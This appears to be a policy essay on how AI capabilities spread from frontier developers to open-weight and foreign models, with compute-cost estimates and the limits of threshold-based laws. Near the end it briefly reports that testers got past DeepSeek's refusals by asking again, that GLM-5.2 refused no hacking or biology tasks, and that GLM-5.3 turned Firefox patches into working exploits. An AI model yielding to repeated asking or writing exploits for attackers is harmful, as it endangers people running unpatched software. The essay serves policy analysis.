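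### Who publishes the weights, and who uses them

In July, the US government's testers at CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though behind the American frontier. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about a fortieth of Anthropic's. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Rundown AI reported in December that this model beat Amazon's newest open-weight model on two coding tests.

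Price is a large part of open-weight models' appeal. At list prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. A company that hosts a model itself can also keep its data in-house and continue using the model if the developer withdraws it. Anthropic's foreign customers had reason to think about that risk after June.

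According to The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that American companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese open-weight models. The chairs consider this a security risk that would take years to undo. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to promote American open models instead.

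Some Western alternatives to Chinese models already exist. The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in late October, and Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of the tasks at about a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85%. Replacing Chinese models with these might ease the committee chairs' worries about China, but it would not slow the spread of capabilities, because a criminal can download Ergo as easily as GLM-5.3. It would help regulators, though, because they can question Amazon or Mistral, and inspect the testing, before the next release.

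### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why capabilities spread and why the leaders can stay ahead all the same. They treat a model's performance, *p*, as the result of two conversions:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The developer invests an amount of money, *i*. The function *fₕ* turns money into arithmetic operations and depends on the price and speed of chips. The function *fₐ* turns operations into performance and depends on the quality of the training methods. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold each year.

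This improvement has two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more performance each year, so the companies with the biggest budgets reach new levels of performance. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual who all want "Capability X". The large developer gets it first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual gets it, the large developer has something better.

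The leaders' advantage can shrink if performance hits a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can't improve it much. A dangerous ability might have a ceiling too. Once a model can guide someone through every step of making a weapon, a better model adds little to the danger, and followers only have to reach the same point to pose a similar risk.

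### How fast does the cost fall?

Frontier capabilities spread mainly because better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Epoch AI found that it halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold a year, and Dario Amodei guessed fourfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also puts the fall at several-fold a year, but reports that it could be tenfold or more. Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions, it adds, can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

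The number of years until a capability needs only a tenth of its original compute is

log 10 ÷ log (yearly fall)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the state laws, will take 10²⁵ FLOP after about 2.1 years. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, that drop takes one year.

Cheaper chips reduce the bill further. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing each year. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million on the assumptions used earlier for Birch, the imaginary start-up. If both trends continue, the same capability would later cost:

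| Years later | Compute, if the need falls threefold a year | Cost | Compute, if it falls tenfold a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $35 million | 10²⁵ | $10 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $8.5 million | 10²⁴ | $770,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $2.1 million | 10²³ | $57,000 |

After three years, a well-funded university could afford the capability on the slower path, and a hobbyist with some savings could afford it on the faster one. The hobbyist's model would be at the very bottom of the range that EU law covers.

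Redwood Research estimates that the leaders' spending on training grows about 2.6-fold a year. Combined with cheaper chips and a threefold gain from better methods, this increases their effective training compute 10.5-fold a year, compared with about fourfold for a follower whose budget stays the same. If the two start level, the follower needs 1.7 years to reach what the leader reached after one, and 3.4 years to reach what the leader reached after two, so its lag grows from eight months to sixteen.

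Real followers haven't fallen behind like that. They have raised their spending too, but they also seem to get a good deal of help. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, over eleven times as much. If better methods alone explained the difference, the compute needed to reach this level would have to fall about 170-fold a year, far beyond any of the estimates. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and OpenAI may not have trained the model very efficiently. But part of the explanation is probably that it takes less compute to match a capability than to reach it first.

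### Distillation and published research

One cheap way to follow a frontier developer is distillation. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer may have spent months on reinforcement learning to get it to solve such problems, but the answers show the solutions, often with the steps. At the $10 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o's output in 2024, a billion tokens of answers would cost $10,000.

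Distillation has limits. A developer still needs a decent pretrained model of its own, and copying a stronger model's answers makes it easier to approach that model than to surpass it. Leading developers can make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning or closing accounts that send suspiciously many queries. They can also release a model only to customers they know, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which keeps strangers from distilling or misusing it. A rule that delays the public release of a dangerous model may therefore also delay attempts to imitate it.

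Published research helps all developers, including the leaders. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 separate improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Moonshot and Z.ai have used one of these improvements, a training method called Muon, in large models. Not all gains from one small contest task will carry over to frontier models, but any developer can use those that do for free.

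The biggest developers now publish less about how they build their models. In 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods, but in 2023 it published almost none of this information for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues point out that unpublished methods spread mainly when employees change jobs, when someone leaks them or when another team has the same idea. Someone who stole a model's weights could use the model without learning the methods behind it.

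### What OpenAI's figures add

In November 2026 OpenAI published unusually direct evidence of how fast a leading developer is improving its models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at roughly 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

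Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The lines show pretraining loss falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

These figures don't show whether the compute needed for a capability falls threefold or tenfold a year, because loss also falls when a developer simply uses more compute. OpenAI attributes most of the speed-up to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI doing the research. The figures are better evidence for the performance effect, because they show that a rival's gap in ability can grow while its lag in months stays the same. A rival six months behind OpenAI trailed it by 0.011 in loss at the old rate, but trails by 0.078 at the new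 rate, which is nearly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The acceleration may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. That fits what OpenAI says about the causes, and a few months of data can't rule it out. Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) notes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models improved enormously through reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's loss curve, makes the same point about reinforcement learning.

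A different kind of measurement shows a smaller speedup by a leading developer. METR found that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and estimated that the growing use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

At least one other company is not far behind on loss. Microsoft tested the base version of its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data, using the same way of splitting text into tokens, and got a loss of 0.819, about the same as the model underlying GPT-5.6. At the recent rate of improvement, going from 0.819 to 0.76 would take about four and a half months. But Microsoft is an unusual follower because of its years as OpenAI's partner. No Chinese developer's score on the same data is available.

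### What the rules leave out

The most obvious gap is developers in other countries. The European Commission could order a Chinese company to withdraw a model, but the order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Users can also remove any safeguards the model has. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and hazardous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

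Many capable models also fall below the compute thresholds, wherever their developers are based. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5, although Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 86 times as much. If these estimates are right, a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, though the two are about equally capable. As the compute needed for each capability falls, more models will be like Kimi K2.5, capable but below the thresholds, even while the number above the thresholds grows.

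Narrow biological models fall furthest below the compute thresholds. An early version of AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a millionth of the threshold in the state laws. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but make an exception for specialised tools, such as models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host. A university laboratory could train such a model without falling under any rule aimed at frontier developers.

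### Buying time

Defenders of frontier rules can accept all of this. Pilz and colleagues claim only that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". They think that time makes the oversight worthwhile. The leading developer reaches a dangerous capability first, so if it has to test for the capability and report the results, governments learn about it before it becomes widespread. Cyber defenders can also use the leading model to fix the weaknesses that a later open-weight model would exploit. AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for the same reason. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that models which would dramatically accelerate cyber threats were only months away.

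Whether six months is enough depends on what has to be done. Flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, gave computer security a fair test. The Next Web reported that security researchers found two critical flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models. PHP's maintainers issued emergency patches on October 21. News of the problem had leaked beforehand, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget. Five days after the patches, the only successful attacks SC Media UK knew of were on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left open.

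Defenders with the best models found the flaws first, and the emergency response took days. This was one of several serious disclosures that month, which people in the industry named "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks the strain on security teams looks like the system working, though he expects the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time. Six months is enough time to find and fix many of the worst flaws in maintained software, but far too little for old equipment in hospitals and factories that nobody updates.

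Patches also create a danger, because a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Exploiting a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, but it can still harm anyone who hasn't updated. The defenders' head start here depends on how quickly a published fix is installed, however far open models lag behind the frontier.

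Governments can do some things in six months. American officials designed their framework for reviewing frontier models in about two, but legislation is slower. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. At the current lag, open-weight models would long since have matched the models that were at the frontier when it passed. A warning therefore helps most when officials already have the powers and staff to act on it. They also have to pass it on to security teams. A review that keeps a new model from those teams for 30 days uses up a sixth of a six-month head start, unless they get access during the review.

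A six-month delay helps defenders least against biological weapons. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind closed models on biology as well as hacking, and human immune systems can't be patched in that time as software can. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could voluntarily tighten their screening within weeks, but a legal duty would take longer, and developing and producing a new vaccine for everyone usually takes longer still. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a much better protein model could easily find a cure for what a weaker one had helped to design. They want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of capabilities that favor attackers this strongly, before a developer publishes the weights.
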